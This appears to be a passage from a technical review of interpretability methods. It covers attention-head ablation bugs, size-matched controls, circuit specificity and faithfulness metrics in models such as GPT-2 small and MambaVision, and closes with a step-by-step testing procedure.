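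Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited some existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small and found that it did not isolate single heads. At each position, a head's weighted sum of values, $z_h(t)$, is a list of 64 numbers. The lists from a layer's 12 heads together make 768 numbers, and the model multiplies them all by one large matrix. This matrix consists of the heads' separate $W_O$ matrices side by side, so the layer's attention output is

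$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)}\, z_h(t)$$

To ablate one head, the code should have set that head's 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. Instead, it set 64 of the 768 resulting numbers to zero, when each already combined contributions from all 12 heads. This erased only a twelfth of the entries in the target head's output, and the same twelfth in every other head's.

Huang scored all 144 heads both ways on a copying task. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. The smaller DistilGPT2 gave a similar result, with a correlation of 0.001 and no overlap.

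Resampling would fail in the same way if the experimenter copied donor values into a slice of the layer's output. Huang's corrected code includes automated tests confirming that it changes only the requested head's 64 numbers and that the model's output returns to normal afterwards.

### Room to fall

Huang also gave GPT-2 small 200 addition problems, such as "Q: 7+12=", and it got none of them right. Accuracy was already zero, so removing any head could not lower it. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that no head matters for arithmetic, when the model can't do the task at all.

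Accuracy on the copying task was 99.5%, high enough that a large drop in performance would show, but a smaller one might not. The average log probability of the right word was −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44. Removing a head could cut that probability by a third without changing which word ranked first.

Huang therefore scored heads by log probability, which can change on both tasks. It averaged −7.44 on arithmetic. But we can learn little about how the model does arithmetic from a change in the probability of an answer it doesn't know. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, advise studying tasks that the model can generally do. They found that GPT-2 small answered 92% of the Mary and John sentences correctly but none of the addition problems.

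### Fresh texts and matched heads

When heads are chosen for their high scores, those scores tend to overstate the heads' effects. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any effect and that each score has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the five highest scores will still average about 0.11, but the same five heads will average about zero when scored again on new texts.

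Huang chose the top five heads on 100 copying prompts and measured them on another 100. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed between the two sets (rank correlation 0.974). On the second set, removing one of the five lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474).

Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads to find out whether other heads would have done as well. Their average effect was 0.029. Huang drew another 1,000 sets that matched the layers of the chosen heads, each with three other heads from the first layer, one from the second and one from the last. These sets averaged 0.051. No random or matched set reached 0.412.

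If $k$ of $B$ control sets do at least as well as the chosen heads, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

which here is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The added ones count the chosen set as one of the possible draws, so the p-value can never be zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the same formula for a more demanding comparison, in which the experimenter applies the whole method to networks with randomised weights. If the method finds equally convincing "important heads" in a random network, the original finding means little.

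Because the ranking was so stable, Huang's top five heads were almost certain to beat random sets, so the p-value is less informative than the size of the gap. The chosen heads had about eight times the effect of other heads in the same layers. The controls also reuse the single-head scores, so they don't test what happens when the five heads fail together.

The heads may not be specific to copying, either. Removing them also lowered the log probability of the right answers in arithmetic. The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, but random sets of heads matched that difference often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads did pass this test. The three first-layer heads can't be induction heads, because induction heads need information from a head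 in an earlier layer. They may do something more general that copying also requires, or zeroing them may damage the model.

### Perturbations of the same size

A network may be fragile at some points, so that any disturbance there causes damage. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision classifies photographs using both attention layers and Mamba layers, which pass information along a sequence by a different mechanism. Kousar and Zia replaced the output of a whole layer, not of a single head, with its average over reference images.

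Ablating an output $x$ by replacing it with its mean $\bar{x}$ adds the change $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. One control added the same numbers in a shuffled order. If the change is (3, −1, 0, 2), the control might be (0, 3, 2, −1). Both vectors have the same length, but the shuffled one no longer has any systematic relation to what the layer computed. A second control kept each number in place and flipped the signs of a random half. The damage from the real ablation beyond that from the control is the part that depends on content.

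In the smallest MambaVision model, real ablation did almost no more damage than shuffled changes. Averaged over 12 layers and 50,000 images, the difference in accuracy between the two was −0.016 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. The layer that a standard analysis would have ranked as most important lost 1.13 points under real ablation and 1.29 points when the changes were shuffled and therefore meaningless.

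The control is mild enough to show a difference in DeiT-Small, a vision transformer with only attention layers, where real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled version. But ablating MambaVision's layers did little damage, 0.34 points on average against 2.10 in DeiT-Small, so there was less damage for content to explain. Relative to that damage, content mattered about as much as in Swin-T, another attention-only vision model.

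Content did matter when several layers were removed together. Removing all six attention layers in the smallest MambaVision model lowered performance by 20.6 points, while shuffled changes to all six, arranged to keep their alignment within each stage of the network, lowered it by 7.8. As with backup heads, testing one layer at a time had hidden the group's contribution.

The test also applies to heads in language models, since they too add vectors to a residual stream, but the numbers from MambaVision don't. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling caused a 10.1-point drop, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. Kousar and Zia warn that shuffling can move large values into channels whose values are normally small. Flipping signs avoids this. A single shuffle can also give a misleading result, so they averaged over ten.

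This control is still needed when resampling from realistic data. When Kousar and Zia replaced a layer's output with its output on another image, the layers ranked almost exactly as they had under mean ablation, but for seven of the 12 layers the replacement did significantly more damage than mean ablation. They attribute the extra damage to the larger change that a random donor image makes.

A matched donor is a further safeguard in the Mary and John task. If the donor's correct answer is " John", general damage will tend to move the logit difference towards zero, but only a signal that favours " John" will make it strongly negative.

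### Components that matter to every task

A set of components can beat random controls and still reveal nothing specific to a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the May 2026 study that checked its zeroing results with averages, shows how often this happens. It tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task and school science questions.

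For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they used gradients to find the top 10% of components, counting each attention head and each MLP as one component. The task's circuit contained every component that appeared in at least half of these lists. The circuits were consistent. With EAP-IG, 88.6% of a typical example's top components were in the task's circuit. On most tasks, zeroing the circuit lowered accuracy on 200 held-out examples more than zeroing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs did.

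They then zeroed the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is zeroed, minus the average loss when the other tasks' circuits are zeroed. With EAP-IG, the gap averaged only 0.7 percentage points, so the circuit for addition was hardly more important to addition than a circuit for answering science questions. Relevance patching, a second gradient method, gave an average gap of 5.4 points.

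This is stronger evidence about MLPs than about heads. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up more than 93% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, only three of the 17 components that appeared in the circuits of all six tasks were heads. One was an attention sink, and the other two attended to relevant words regardless of the task.

Circuits made of individual MLP neurons had the opposite problem. They were specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points under the two methods, but a typical example shared only about 4% of its neurons with the task's circuit.

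Boolean logic was an exception, because zeroing its circuit did little more harm than zeroing random components. This may be partly because accuracy had little room to fall. Four of the five models answered only 57% to 72% of these questions correctly, and guessing between "true" and "false" would give about 50%.

Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros made little difference to these conclusions. The component circuits' accuracy losses correlated at 0.97 with those from zeroing, and the specificity gaps were still small, at 1.6 and 6.9 points. The researchers did not test resampling. The method of finding circuits mattered much more. The circuits that the two gradient methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

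### How faithfulness scores shifted in 2024

Faithfulness tests what a set of heads or connections can do when the experimenter replaces everything else. One common definition, which Mueller and colleagues use, is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every component receives replacement activations. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 2.0 for the circuit and −2.5 for nothing, the circuit's faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 75%. Wang and colleagues instead divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which would give 57% for the same measurements.

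In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% faithfulness for their circuit after replacing whole heads, although they described the circuit as a set of connections. Replacing connections instead, and only at the positions the circuit specified, gave a median well above 100%. Scores were consistently lower when signals were replaced at every position.

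Even the choice to average before or after dividing changed the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 100%, but the average of the ratios is (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Averaging the ratios also gave a substantially higher score on the real circuit. Scores varied widely between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100% did not mean that the circuit worked on every sentence.

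The study also used tiny transformers compiled from short programs, where the right answer is known. One program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same on every text, like source A's constant 5. Zeroing destroys this signal, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that method. It doesn't count under resampling, which leaves the signal intact. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on such programs, but all three were perfect when the researchers judged them against the circuit that resampling requires.

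### Benchmarks since then

The 2025 benchmark *MIB* fixes the donor for every text, so different methods face the same test. It also avoids choosing a circuit size. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's links to all of them, and calculate the average distance from perfect faithfulness. Zero is the best score. These are some of the results for the Mary and John task:

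| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every link | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching with donors | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution patching with means | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients (input version) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Methods that searched with donors had an advantage because the test also used donors. The poor result for real patching in Qwen is more surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few texts because it was slow. They also suggest that testing connections one at a time can't predict the effect of replacing many together, so an accurate score for each connection doesn't guarantee a good circuit.

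To check the methods against a right answer, they also trained a small model to perform the task by a known mechanism. They based this on *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), which trains transformers to carry out the steps of a given program in chosen components and prevents all other components from affecting the output. The best method ranked a link from the true mechanism above a link outside it 81% of the time. Real patching did so 28% of the time, less often than random scores, at 44%.

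*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped in a competition built on *MIB*.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness can identify the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size, scoring faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. They judged the circuits' answers on another 100 prompts, usually by counting how often they matched the full model's. Among circuits from four automatic search methods on four language-model tasks, the one with the better faithfulness score under resampling gave the worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Across all four methods, the figure was 18% with resampling, 28% with means and 41% with zeros.

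Most of the resampling errors were small. The favoured circuit was on average one or two percentage points worse, or one or two prompts in 100, so a new sample of prompts might reverse many of these cases. Zeroing could produce much larger errors. On the greater-than task, Geng and colleagues made new circuits by replacing parts of the published one with other components. Zeroing favoured the worse circuit in 53% of pairs, and that circuit's answers were on average 26 percentage points worse.

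They attribute the errors to the unnatural state of the rest of the network. To test this, they chose 100 errors that had persisted on new prompts and restored the original activations of some links outside the circuits. In 96 cases, at least one of these changes made the score favour the better circuit. Trying up to 50 changes per case made success more likely, but a change counted only if it also worked on held-out prompts.

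The score of a single connection largely avoids this problem. For whole circuits, the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports faithfulness separately for several replacement methods, and also reports how much the circuit changes when the data are resampled.

A new sample of similar sentences is also an easier test than a new kind of sentence. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit derived from sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A score of 0.07 is already poor, so the circuit was a weak explanation of GPT-2's behavior even on the two-person sentences.

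A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, as GPT-2 small's backup heads showed, so a faithfulness score also needs a completeness test. For a single head, the equivalent test is to resample it together with its likely backups.

### A procedure for one head and one connection

These checks combine into one procedure, illustrated here with a Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small and its connection from " Mary" to the final " to".

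1. **State the claim.** It might be that this head carries the identity of the right name from position 2 to position 14, as measured by the logit difference between " Mary" and " John".
2. **Choose donors that isolate the claim.** "When Anna and John went to the store, John gave a book to" changes the right name but keeps its place and the repetition of " John". Donors with three new names give a broader second test.
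3. **Check the model and the metric.** The model should do the task well on the original sentences, and also on the donors if they have a right answer.
4. **Check the code.** The head's 14 contributions should add up to its output. Using the original as its own donor should change nothing, and so should resampling "When", which is the same in both texts. Only the chosen head's signal at position 14 should change directly.
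5. **Separate the texts.** Use one set to choose the head and connection and another to measure them, preferably with new names and sentence templates in the second.
6. **Measure the effect.** Swap the key and value at position 2 for destination 14 only, then repeat with the value alone and the key alone. With a fixed number of runs, use many originals with one donor each.
7. **Run the controls.** Measure the same connection in the other 143 heads. The 11 others in the same layer are a useful comparison, but with so few the p-value can't be lower than 1/12, or 0.083. For a size-matched control, take the change in the head's 64 numbers before $W_O$, flip random signs, and rescale it so that the change in the head's output has its original length. Average over at least ten sets of flips. Then test the head on an unrelated task.
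8. **Look for backups.** Resample the connection together with the same connection in heads that behave similarly, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones.
9. **Vary the method.** Repeat the measurement with mean replacement and with other donors. Méloux and colleagues recommend such variation because changing the strength of the noise they used to corrupt inputs changed which links appeared in GPT-2 small's circuits.
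10. **Calculate the uncertainty.** Draw the original texts again with replacement, a few thousand times, and recalculate the average effect each time. If a text has several donors, keep its results together, because they are not independent.

In an invented result from 400 fresh sentences, resampling the connection changes the logit difference by −0.80 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between sentences. The standard error is 0.05, so the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to −0.70. Sign-flipped changes of the same size have an average effect of −0.06. Two of the other 143 heads have effects at least as large, which gives a p-value of 3/144, or 0.02. The three heads' separate effects add up to −2.6, but resampling all three together gives −3.4. The experimenter should report all of these figures along with the donors and the metric, because the −0.80 average does not show the variation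 between sentences or the part of the joint effect that appears only when all three heads are resampled together.
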